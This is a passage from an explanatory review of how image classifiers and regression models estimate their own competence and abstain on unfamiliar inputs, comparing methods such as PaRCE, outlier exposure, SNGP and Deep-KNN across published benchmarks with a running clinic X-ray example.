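where Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution and z is an adjustable constant. For example, let μ be 0.010, σ be 0.005 and z be 0 for every class. An ordinary image with an error of 0.010 then gets a familiarity of 0.98. At an error of 0.020 it is 0.5, and at 0.035 it is 0.001. PaRCE multiplies this by the classifier's softmax confidence. If that is 0.96 each time, the three competence scores are 0.94, 0.48 and 0.001.

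The constant z solves ALICE's problem with typical images. Pohland and Tomlin choose it so that the average score on familiar images matches the classifier's accuracy on them. But this calibrates the scores only for familiar images.

PaRCE was compared with 11 other scores on three datasets by how well each separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got right. On pictures of a simulated moon, where the unfamiliar images contained astronauts and buildings, PaRCE had an AUC of 0.99 and the next best score had 0.87. On pictures of a park, the AUCs were 0.98 and 0.97. On German speed limit signs, where the unfamiliar sign was the 20 km/h limit, PaRCE's AUC of 0.94 was no better than softmax confidence's. A 20 sign looks much like the other signs, so the autoencoder can probably rebuild it well even though the classifier has no label for it.

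In another test, closer to the clinic's problem, Pohland and Tomlin changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, sharpness or noise of familiar images, so every image still had a correct label. PaRCE scores tended to stay near 1 when the classifier's accuracy remained high and to fall towards 0 when its accuracy became low. PaRCE separated these two groups better than any other score on each dataset, with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.87. It was much worse at separating medium from low accuracy on the park images, with an AUC of 0.57. Even so, an estimator with a built-in zero can give some unusual images higher scores.

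#### A vehicle on a simulated moon

In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) used these scores to steer a simulated lunar vehicle. The vehicle's image classifier had learned to recognise terrain on an uninhabited moon. The tests required the vehicle to drive around astronauts, ladders and a habitat, none of which were in the training data.

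Some versions of the controller used one score for the whole image. Others also scored each region by how well a network could fill it in from its surroundings. When a score fell below a threshold, the vehicle backed up and turned or chose a path that avoided the low-scoring regions. Each controller had 50 trials.

| Scores | Response to a low score | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Collided at least once |
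|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 38% | 70% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| Regions | Back up and turn | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Regions | Choose another path | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Both | Back up and turn | 88% | 12% | 2% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 0% | 4% |

(A vehicle could collide and still reach its goal.)

With only the whole-image score, the vehicle rarely hit anything but made little progress. The controllers with regional scores were nearly as safe, and they reached the goal more often than the controller with no scores. A minimum-competence default therefore hinders the vehicle less when it covers less of the input. If only a ladder gets a low score, the vehicle can still drive elsewhere.

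The differences among the regional controllers are small. Each had 50 trials, so collision rates of 2 and 10 percent mean collisions in one and five trials. Pohland and Tomlin attribute some of the remaining collisions to the camera's narrow view and to the vehicle having no memory of obstacles once they leave that view.

The scenes also suited this default because the unfamiliar objects were all things the vehicle should not hit. A harmless unfamiliar object, such as an odd shadow on flat ground, would have shown the drawbacks of unnecessary caution. Regional scores help only if the unfamiliarity is limited to part of the image. The new scanner changes the contrast of the entire X-ray, so the clinic could not confine the low score to one region.

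### Chance level instead of zero

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, use the same split between familiar and unfamiliar, but they fill in the unknown probability with chance level instead of zero. For a classifier with M labels,

confidence in a label = P(familiar | x) × P(label | x, familiar) + P(unfamiliar | x) × 1/M

They estimate P(familiar | x) by comparing two density models. One describes how common images like x are in the training data, and the other how common they are in a large collection of miscellaneous images. If familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common overall, P(familiar | x) is r / (r + 1), where r is the first density divided by the second. With the clinic's three labels and a label probability of 0.99 for familiar images, the confidence is 98 percent at r = 100, 66 percent at r = 1 and 34 percent at r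 = 0.01.

Each density model is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Meinke and Hein keep the Gaussians for the miscellaneous images wider than those for the training data. The wider Gaussians fade more slowly with distance, so r shrinks towards zero as an image gets further from the training data. They prove that the confidence must then approach 1/M, even for a ReLU network whose own confidence would approach 100 percent. They can also calculate an upper limit on the confidence across a region around an image.

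To test this, they started from 200 images of random noise for each of five datasets and searched the region around each one for an image with higher confidence than the median familiar image. The search never succeeded against their own model, but it always did against a plain classifier and against a Mahalanobis detector closely related to the one in ALICE, so someone could probably deceive an ALICE-style estimator too.

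The guarantee adds little for ordinary photographs. The model separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 94.2 percent. Outlier exposure, a method that trains on the same miscellaneous images but has no guarantee, reached 95.3 percent. The theorem applies to images that are far from the training data in a distance computed from their pixels. An X-ray from the new scanner may be close by that measure, and then the theorem does not guarantee low confidence.

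### Training for low confidence

In outlier exposure, developers train the classifier on its usual labelled images and, at the same time, on unrelated images for which the target is an equal probability for every label. This method needs no density model, but the result depends on which unrelated images they choose.

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, argue that the extra images should resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the system will meet in use. It does no harm if familiar images are mixed in. The clinic could therefore use a batch of unlabelled X-rays from both scanners. For the old scanner's X-rays, the push towards equal probabilities competes with the training on correct labels. For the new scanner's X-rays there is nothing to compete with it. Choi and colleagues give the low-confidence target half the weight of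 the ordinary one. If a familiar X-ray counts equally in both parts of the training, the best compromise for its confidence is

(1 + 0.5 × 1/3) / 1.5 = 78 percent

The best output for an unfamiliar X-ray is chance level, 33 percent. Choi and colleagues prove that a network with a low enough training loss separates the two groups if they do not overlap and the network's outputs change smoothly. The proof covers only inputs close to the images in the two groups, so images from a third scanner could still get any score.

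In their tests, they set the threshold to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar images and measured how many familiar ones the method wrongly flagged. When the familiar images were from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from quite different datasets, the method flagged 1.0 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for outlier exposure and 30.9 percent for plain softmax confidence. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 94.7 to 93.6 percent. But when they trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as the unfamiliar images, the method flagged 66 percent of the familiar images.

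This training would also cause a problem for the clinic, whose new scanner produces images of the same three conditions. It would push the competence estimates for all of these images towards 33 percent, including images the classifier labels correctly.

Another version from Choi and colleagues requires no data from the new domain. It lowers confidence on familiar images that the classifier got wrong in validation. On tissue slides from two hospitals outside the training data, accuracy was 82.5 percent on the 90 percent of slides where the classifier was most confident, compared with 75.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was negligible on satellite images from later years. This version lowers confidence on inputs that resemble the classifier's past mistakes, rather than assigning a default to every unfamiliar input.

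### A "none of these" label

Another option is to add a "none of these" label and train the classifier to use it on unrelated images. The added label can take all the probability, so the original labels can fall to zero, the minimum, whereas training for equal probabilities lowers them only to chance level. For example, if a classifier has three original labels and none covers tumours, an X-ray that shows a tumour should get zero for each of them, and 33 percent is too high.

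An ordinary added label does not solve the problem of ReLU networks being overconfident far from the data, because its score grows linearly like the others and nothing ensures that it grows fastest. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, therefore compute the added label's score from the squares of the features, with only positive weights, so that it eventually exceeds the other labels' linear scores.

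In the earlier example of an X-ray with growing brightness α, the score for "normal" was 0.7α + 0.4 and the score for "pneumonia" was 0.2α. Suppose the score for "none of these" is 0.1α² − 2.

| α | "Normal", without the added label | "Normal", with it | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 69% | 3% |
| 5 | 95% | 92% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 35% | 64% |
| 20 | 99.997% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

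The confidence in "normal" still rises to 92 percent before it falls. Rashid and colleagues' proof covers only what happens in the limit, and how soon the added label takes over depends on the training.

Both versions were tested on noise images scaled up 10,000 times, using a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. The squared version accepted none of them on any of five datasets. The version with the ordinary added label accepted between 0 and 100 percent, depending on the dataset and the type of noise, and its results often varied a lot between training runs. On more realistic images the two versions were about equally good. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they accepted 6.0 and 5.7 percent of the unfamiliar images, while a standard classifier accepted 51 percent. The squaring therefore matters mainly for extreme inputs, and the improvement on realistic ones comes from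 training on 300,000 unrelated images.

This approach has a weakness, because the "none of these" label can also take probability away from images that have a correct label. Rashid and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that corrupted photographs may resemble the unrelated training images. In their test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary added label was among the methods whose calibration got worse fastest, though the squared version did better. Outlier exposure was among the best methods.

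### Distance-aware models

A Gaussian process returns to a default as part of how it makes predictions. It predicts a value for a new input from the training examples, giving more weight to those more similar to the input. Suppose a Gaussian process has learned from a single X-ray that "normal" leads "pneumonia" by 4, which means a confidence of 98 percent. With a common similarity function, the predicted lead is 2.4 for an X-ray one unit away, 0.5 at two units and 0.04 at three. The confidence falls to 92, 63 and 51 percent, respectively.

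Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior, which is what the developers assumed before seeing any examples. For a classifier, the prior usually favors no class, so the prediction is at chance level. But if the developers use a Gaussian process to estimate competence directly, they can choose another prior. With a prior of 1 percent, the estimator reports close to minimum competence by default, and with a prior of 92 percent it reports the base rate.

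The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar, since two X-rays can differ in most of their pixels and still show the same thing. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which measures similarity with a neural network's features. It replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives the formulas for the class scores and their variance:

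class scores = Bφ(x)

variance = φ(x)ᵀ (ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹ φ(x)

Here φ(x) (phi) is a list of cosines computed from the image's features, B contains the learned weights, Ψ (psi) collects the same cosines for the training images and I is the identity matrix. The variance is low for an image that resembles many training images and high for one that resembles none. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the scores are bounded, unlike those of a ReLU network. SNGP shrinks the scores when the variance is high, which moves the probabilities towards chance level.

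This works only if unfamiliar images have unfamiliar features. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the variance depends on an image's distance from the training data in the network's hidden layers. A classifier trained only to tell three conditions apart may give a tumour the same features as a patch of pneumonia. The distance is then close to zero, so the last layer outputs high confidence. To make this less likely, SNGP applies spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between inputs. In networks where each layer adds a correction to its input, this also helps keep different inputs apart.

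Keeping inputs apart is not always an advantage. If a classifier gives pneumonia the same features on both scanners, it is ignoring differences unrelated to the disease, and its label for the new image is probably right. A model that preserved those differences would report low confidence for no good reason. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) makes the related point that distances between raw inputs may mean little and the network needs some freedom to find better ones. But a network trained on images from a single scanner cannot learn from them which differences between scanners to ignore.

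### How the methods compare now

The July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network. It reports that SNGP matches the calibration and OOD detection of a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged, with about as much computation as running one network. Unlike an ensemble, however, SNGP cannot reveal when different networks that fit the same training data disagree about an unfamiliar image.

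In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) compared a range of methods on ImageNet, all with the same type of network. The plain network was hard to beat at abstaining on likely mistakes among familiar images, but deep ensembles and several other methods were clearly better at detecting very different images, such as close-ups of textures.

Evidential models were among the worst at both tasks. These models estimate the amount of evidence for each class and are meant to return to a uniform prior when there is none. Their poor results suggest that developers should not assume a method will return to its default just because it was designed to.

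Hofman and colleagues measured OOD detection by AUC. Like average precision, AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a method could get a perfect AUC without reporting anything close to minimum competence. Developers need to check the scores themselves, for instance by leaving one scanner out of the training data and seeing what the estimator returns for its images.

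## Does an unfamiliar input mean the model will fail?

Defaulting to minimum competence means assuming the model will get every unfamiliar input wrong. That assumption is correct for the X-ray of a tumour but only a guess for images from the new scanner. Several groups have measured how often the guess is right.

### Novelty and failure

Guérin and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from inputs outside the model's scope, which are those the model gets wrong. Scope depends on the model as well as the training data, so two classifiers trained on the same images can have different scopes, even though the same inputs are out-of-distribution for both.

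The ten X-rays from the clinic's invented morning include every combination:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner (familiar) | 5 images | 2 images |
| New scanner (unfamiliar) | 2 images | 1 image |

Suppose the clinic had a perfect novelty detector and abstained on exactly the three images from the new scanner. It would prevent one mistake but discard two correct answers. Engineers would call discarding those answers a loss of availability, meaning the system's readiness to deliver a correct service. The clinic would also let through both mistakes on the old scanner's images, which is a loss of safety. Better novelty detection would fix neither problem, because the detector is already perfect.

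Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of this type, using the known origin of each image. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks. They tested each pair with two network architectures, for a total of 54 scenarios. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, every abstention was justified, but the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's mistakes in the median scenario. The missed mistakes were all on familiar images. In the other scenarios, the detector missed a larger share of mistakes, and many of its abstentions were unnecessary.

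The accuracies from the brightness example show how large these effects can be. Suppose the detector accepts all 1,000 original test images and rejects all 1,000 brightened copies.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on the copies | Share of all mistakes caught | Share of abstentions that prevented a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 38% | 91% | 62% |

At a brightness factor of 2, four in five abstentions are over-cautious refusals. The share of mistakes caught also depends on the mixture of originals and copies. With only 100 copies at that brightness, the detector would catch about 24 percent of the mistakes, because most would then be on the originals.

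Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a detector by how well it catches the classifier's mistakes. The choice of test matters because the six real detectors they compared ranked differently on catching mistakes than on detecting novelty. They also suggest fitting the detector only on training images that the classifier gets right. For one simple detector, this raised the average share of mistakes caught from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of abstentions that were justified stayed at about 68 percent.

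Other researchers still score detectors on novelty, but they disagree about what counts as out-of-distribution, so their tests differ. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a "full-spectrum" test in which a detector should accept shifted images of known classes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a detector should flag them, because the shift can make a network's output unreliable. Neither rule takes into account whether the classifier labels a shifted image correctly. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that current metrics mostly evaluate the detection of outliers separately from mistakes on familiar inputs, and calls for evaluating them together.

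### Accuracy on 32 unseen domains

The clinic's problem is closest to the one studied in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used six datasets that each show the same classes in several domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained classifiers on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested them on the remaining one. Repeating this for every domain gave 32 tasks.

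For each task they trained nine classifiers. Three had different architectures and ordinary training, and six used training methods designed to improve performance on new domains. They computed nine scores for each of the 288 classifiers, making 2,592 experiments. Some of the scores, such as softmax confidence, come from the classifier's output. Others measure how unusual an image's features are. Deep-KNN, for instance, is the distance from the image's features to those of the nearest training image.

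They set their abstention threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar validation images, which a developer can do without any data from the new domain. The clinic would choose the threshold that sends 5 percent of the old scanner's images to a radiologist, then apply it unchanged to the new scanner.

The table shows median results. The gain is the accuracy on accepted images minus the accuracy on all images from the unseen domain, in percentage points.

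| Dataset | What changes between domains | Deep-KNN: gain | Deep-KNN: accepted | Softmax: gain | Softmax: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 11 | 66% | 7 | 84% |
| OfficeHome | photographs, product pictures, art, clip art | 8 | 82% | 8 | 84% |
| VLCS | the photograph collection | 2 | 87% | 2 | 93% |
| TerraIncognita | the location of a wildlife camera | 32 | 37% | 4 | 85% |
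| DomainNet | six styles of picture | 4 | 85% | 3 | 94% |
| SVIRO | the car model, in pictures of back seats | 4 | 28% | 4 | 60% |

The assumption behind the minimum-competence default therefore has some basis. For most scores, accuracy fell as images became more unusual, and abstaining on the most unusual ones raised accuracy in every dataset. But accuracy often remained lower than on familiar images. For the images that Deep-KNN accepted, it was still 8 points lower on TerraIncognita and 13 points lower on OfficeHome.

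Unseen domains can differ greatly in difficulty, even within one dataset such as VLCS. When the unseen domain was Caltech-101, accuracy on the accepted images was 13 points higher than on familiar images. Abstention contributed only 2 of those points, so Caltech-101 was easier than the familiar domains to begin with. When the unseen domain was LabelMe, the images had familiar features and Deep-KNN accepted 98 percent of them, but accuracy was 27 points below the familiar level. No score reached the familiar accuracy on LabelMe at any threshold.

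The choice of score made a large difference. Mahalanobis distance, which the ALICE score uses to judge familiarity, raised accuracy by only 1 point on PACS and 5 on TerraIncognita, and lowered it by 1 on DomainNet. The training method mattered much less, and none of the six methods designed for new domains consistently and significantly improved accuracy on accepted images over ordinary training.

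### Why the same threshold pays on one dataset and not on another

Deep-KNN rejected most of the images from both TerraIncognita and SVIRO, but the rejected images were very different. To see this, suppose that the classifiers are right on 50 percent of unseen TerraIncognita images and 96 percent of unseen SVIRO images. These are round numbers that fit the gains if accuracy on familiar images is about 90 and 100 percent. Out of 100 images from each unseen domain, the threshold then produces:

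| | TerraIncognita | SVIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 30 | 28 |
| Accepted and wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Rejected but right | 20 | 68 |
| Rejected and wrong | 43 | 4 |

The system gives up about one right answer for every two mistakes it prevents on TerraIncognita, and 17 right answers for every mistake it prevents on SVIRO. A classifier that is already right 96 percent of the time can gain at most 4 percentage points of accuracy by abstaining.

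Deep-KNN's novelty score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, but it does not measure whether the difference matters for predicting the label. A new car has different seats and windows, which probably changes the features of every picture, even when the classifier can still identify who or what is on the seat. A new camera location also changes every picture, and in that case accuracy fell sharply.

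The SVIRO results also varied widely between cars, which the median doesn't show. With the Volkswagen Tiguan as the unseen car, Deep-KNN raised accuracy by 1 percentage point and accepted 43 percent of the images. With the Tesla, it raised accuracy by 21 points but accepted only 5 percent. If nearly all the accepted Tesla images were classified correctly, accuracy before any rejections was about 79 percent. In that case, of the 95 images rejected in every 100, about 74 had also been classified correctly. Accuracy can therefore rise substantially even when most abstentions are unnecessary. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on how much harm mistakes and abstentions cause.

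Softmax confidence gained the same 4 points on SVIRO while accepting more than twice as many images. On TerraIncognita it looks much worse than Deep-KNN, but part of the gap is due to the threshold. Müller and colleagues also compared two other scores across all levels of coverage: ViM, which relies on features, and the highest class score before softmax. The two had similar trade-offs between accuracy and coverage on TerraIncognita and PACS. ViM was more accurate at the 95 percent threshold mainly because it rejected more images.

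A stricter threshold might therefore have made the output-based score about as accurate, but developers without labels from the new domain do not know they need one. A feature-based score automatically becomes stricter when images look different, which helped with the wildlife cameras but reduced coverage unnecessarily with the cars.

Feature-based scores have a clearer advantage when some of the inputs belong to new classes. Müller and colleagues added images from new classes to 16 of the test domains, up to a quarter of the total. ViM rejected these images best, and its accuracy gain grew the most as their share increased. If the clinic expects tumours as well as a new scanner, it has more reason to use a feature-based score, even though it will lose some correct labels.

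### Setting a target for accuracy

The 95 percent threshold fixes how many familiar images the system rejects, not how accurate it is on the rest. Müller and colleagues therefore tried a second rule:

1. Using familiar validation images, fit a curve that converts the novelty score into the probability of a mistake. The curve may only rise as the score rises.
2. Accept an image only if this probability is no higher than the classifier's average error rate on familiar images.

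If the clinic's classifier is right on 92 percent of the old scanner's images, the rule accepts images with an estimated error probability of up to 8 percent. If the curve is correct, accuracy on accepted images from the old scanner is at least 92 percent. This holds for the new scanner only if the same score corresponds to the same error rate on both machines. A score that corresponds to an 8 percent error rate on the old scanner could correspond to 20 percent on the new one, and the clinic would need labelled images to find out.

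With ViM, the model's accuracy on accepted images matched its accuracy on familiar data in most cases, but ViM accepted few images. The output-based score accepted more and often missed that accuracy level, for example on TerraIncognita. Müller and colleagues call the approach tentative because some domains still fell well short. Their results suggest that a developer can often restore the familiar level of accuracy by accepting fewer images, but cannot know in advance whether a particular domain will be an exception.

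### Do detectors answer the wrong questions?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more fundamental criticism, that a classifier trained only on familiar classes has no reason to learn what separates those classes from everything else. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs might use only a few features, and it would then confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane happened to have the cat features.

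The problem appeared in a network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Using the Mahalanobis distance of its features to detect pictures of dogs gave an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had not required the network to tell them apart.

Larger networks had the same problem to a lesser degree. For four ImageNet models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never gets to train on the unfamiliar images, but even this classifier could not completely separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Its error was still over 5 percent for the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data.

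Even when the features contain the necessary information, it may be unclear which of them a detector should use. Li and colleagues picked the combinations of features that best separated familiar images from one particular unfamiliar dataset. This improved the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and developers do not know which kind of unfamiliar data they will face.

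Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty have a different weakness, because the classifier can also be unsure about a familiar image that is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so several labels could be right. Uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about familiar images.

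Li and colleagues also examined common remedies:

- Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes. But it reduced accuracy by over 10 percent on shifted images of known classes. Given its good calibration in the tests by Rashid and colleagues, it may make a classifier's confidence more honest while making the classifier itself worse.
- An extra class for unfamiliar objects worked only for objects similar to its training examples. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
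- Methods that measure uncertainty about the network's weights got worse with more training data. With enough familiar data the weights become certain, although unfamiliar inputs still exist.

They recommend that developers decide whether to detect a shift or handle it well. One of their examples is images from a different hospital, which a model should often handle instead of just flagging.

Only some of these criticisms apply to a competence estimator, whose task is to predict mistakes. If a photograph shows a cup and a book and only "book" counts as right, the classifier may well be wrong, and a low score is a useful warning even though the photograph is familiar. But when the dog gets a confident "cat", the estimate is too high whether the aim is to detect novelty or to predict mistakes, so that criticism does apply.

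One of Li and colleagues' language examples is open to the opposite objection. They took a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 95 percent of pairs from another dataset, SNLI. They count this as a failure of detection. But SNLI has the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of those pairs correctly, in which case rejecting them would have been a mistake. We would need the model's accuracy on SNLI to know.

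Two of the earlier papers suggest replies. Guérin and colleagues would test whether the scores detect mistakes instead of novelty, which avoids the mismatch between uncertainty and unfamiliarity. Müller and colleagues show that imperfect scores can still raise accuracy in many new domains. Neither reply solves the problem of overlapping features, though. If an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, any score computed from those features will be the same for both.

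### How well scores rank mistakes

A score designed to detect novelty may predict mistakes poorly, so it helps to look at familiar inputs separately. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores on 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, of which the classifier got 708 wrong. One of the five, the distance score, measured how far an image's features were from the average features of its predicted class.

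| Score | AUC for ranking mistakes | Mistakes among the 5,000 most trusted images | Coverage with a 5% risk target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.923 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Confidence and entropy combined | 0.924 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 48 | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 | 80.6% |

For the last column, Gogulapati chose thresholds using 1,000 labelled images, so that a statistical upper limit on the selective risk was below 5 percent. With 250 labelled images, no threshold met this requirement for feature distance or for the combination of all three, so a system using either would have abstained on every image. Confidence alone still allowed about 71 percent coverage.

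Adding a measure of novelty made the ranking worse. This evidence comes from only one training run, one dataset and a simple measure of distance. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no shifted images, so its results apply only to familiar inputs. They suggest that a novelty score should not override confidence on those inputs.

Results from video recognition are similar. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares softmax confidence with scores from research on novelty detection. On three of four datasets, confidence was better at separating mistakes from correct predictions than the "energy" score, which combines all the class scores into one number. The largest difference was on the Kinetics-600 dataset, where confidence had an AUC of 0.873 and energy had 0.801. On the fourth dataset the two were almost equal.

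As inputs become less familiar, confidence also gets less useful. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured this by comparing a system with a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share a of all inputs and the system answers a share c of them, the best possible accuracy on the answered inputs is

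1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

The clinic's classifier is right on seven of the ten X-rays, so a perfect ranking would reach 100 percent accuracy at 70 percent coverage. Ranking by the scores in the original table gives an accuracy of six in seven, or 86 percent, at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call this 14-point difference the selective classification gap.

Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap between the classifiers' accuracy and that of a perfect ranking on CIFAR-10 images with increasingly severe artificial corruptions, and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer whose test images come from a different hospital than its training images. The gap widened as the corruptions became more severe, and it also widened with the move to a new hospital. They conclude that abstaining no longer leaves the classifiers with the easy inputs and that the classifiers become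 confidently wrong.

The size of the gap depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the scores rank its answers. Suppose a system ranks its answers at random. At 50 percent coverage, the gap is 6 points if the classifier is right 94 percent of the time and 45 points if it is right 55 percent of the time, because the less accurate classifier has more mistakes to let through. A wider gap under shift therefore shows that more avoidable mistakes remain after abstention, which is what matters to a user, but the scores have not necessarily become worse at ordering inputs.

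The analysis also explains why recalibration helps only to a limited extent. If developers rescale all the scores but keep them in the same order, the system accepts the same inputs at any given coverage. In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Averaging several networks, which can change the order, reduced the gap the most.

A minimum-competence default changes the order because it moves every unfamiliar input to the bottom. Whether this helps can depend on the coverage. If the clinic gives its three new-scanner images a score of zero and answers only the top five X-rays, all five labels are right, compared with four out of five under the original scores. If it needs to answer seven, it has to include the two low-scoring old-scanner X-rays that the model gets wrong, because they now rank above the new scanner's images. Accuracy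 is then 71 percent (five out of seven), compared with 86 percent under the original scores.

### Measurements outside the training range

In the studies so far, the model predicts a label that is either right or wrong. When a model predicts a measurement, it can miss by a little or a lot, and an interval shows how large an error to expect. In October 2026, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis tested 12 methods for producing such intervals on seven engineering datasets (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*). The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Here, "hit rate" means the share that did, because "coverage" already means the share of inputs answered.

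They tested each method on three levels of shift. At the first level, the test data were a random part of the familiar data. At the second, the test data overlapped with the training data but contained more cases from one end of a range, such as hot days. At the third, the test data came from conditions that were rare or absent in the training data.

On familiar data, the four methods based on conformal prediction, which sets interval widths using held-out examples, had hit rates of at least 94.6 percent on every dataset. Under the mild shift, most methods' average hit rates fell only slightly, but their hit rates in the worst subgroup were 5 to 10 points below those averages. Under the severe shift, the average hit rates of the 11 methods that always return an interval fell to between 40 and 75 percent.

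The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new input and abstains when there are too few of them to support a finite interval. The table compares its abstentions under the severe shift with how much the other methods' typical prediction error grew.

| Prediction | Training data → unseen data | Growth in typical error | Abstentions |
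|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | up to 28 days old → older | 3.6 times | 97% |
| Heating needs of buildings | up to 25% glazing → 40% | 5.6 times | 100% |
| Output of a power plant | coolest 75% of hours → hottest 25% | 1.4 times | 95% |
| Resistance of yacht hulls | lower speeds → higher speeds | 70 times | 100% |
| Wear of a ship's gas turbine | up to 21 knots → 24 to 27 knots | 14 times | 100% |
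| Remaining life of turbofan engines | one type of fault → an additional type | 1.4 times | 37% |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | before December → from December on | 2 times | 68% |

Errors grew by a factor of 1.4 for the power plant and 70 for the yachts, but the method abstained almost as often for the power plant as for the yachts. For the turbofan engines, errors also grew by a factor of 1.4, but the method abstained on only 37 percent of inputs. Its abstentions reflect how little the new inputs overlap with the old ones rather than how wrong the predictions are.

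The abstentions were still reasonable, because the method is supposed to return an interval only when it has evidence for one. Data from the cool hours alone could not have shown that the power plant's output would stay fairly predictable in the heat. When the method did answer, its intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time on most datasets. The exception was concrete, where it answered only 3 percent of the cases and its intervals contained the true value in 67 percent of those.

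Whether a model fails on an unfamiliar input depends on the model as well as the input. In the heating data, buildings with 40 percent glazing were equally unfamiliar to all the models, and the true average for them was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. Two models built from decision trees predicted an average of 22.8, the same as at 25 percent glazing, because such models repeat the last value they learned when an input goes beyond the training range. An ensemble of neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5.

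Intervals can also rank predictions by risk fairly well while understating the risk. Under the severe shift, the ensemble's intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match). Yet its hit rate was only 60 percent, because even the wider intervals were too narrow. A user could still rely on such an estimator to decide which predictions to check first, although its competence estimates would be too high. For tree-based methods that predict the ends of the interval directly, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so widening all their intervals by the same factor would not make them a better guide to which predictions are riskier.

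In the carbon monoxide data, winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor changed the relation between the inputs and the right answer, so the same readings could correspond to a different concentration. At most 1.6 percent of the winter readings fell outside the training range on any single input, so a simple range check would have passed nearly all of them. But the hit rate of a Gaussian process fell from at least 93 percent on held-out readings from before December to between 69 and 74 percent in each month from December to March. A score computed from the inputs alone cannot detect a change in how they relate to the right answer.

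Developers cannot rely on familiar data to choose the best method for an unseen domain. Lawal and colleagues tuned their methods on familiar data and checked whether the improvements carried over. Improvements in validation correlated with improvements on familiar test data (rank correlation 0.33) and under the mild shift (0.40), but hardly at all under the severe shift (0.04). They recommend testing a method on a random sample and also on data held back according to the variable that will change in use, such as temperature or season.

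## What do language models do with questions outside what they have learned?

The classifiers in the earlier studies could abstain only if developers added a score and a threshold. A language model can also abstain in the text it writes, by saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. When it lacks the knowledge to answer and doesn't abstain, it usually writes something plausible but false, which researchers call a hallucination.

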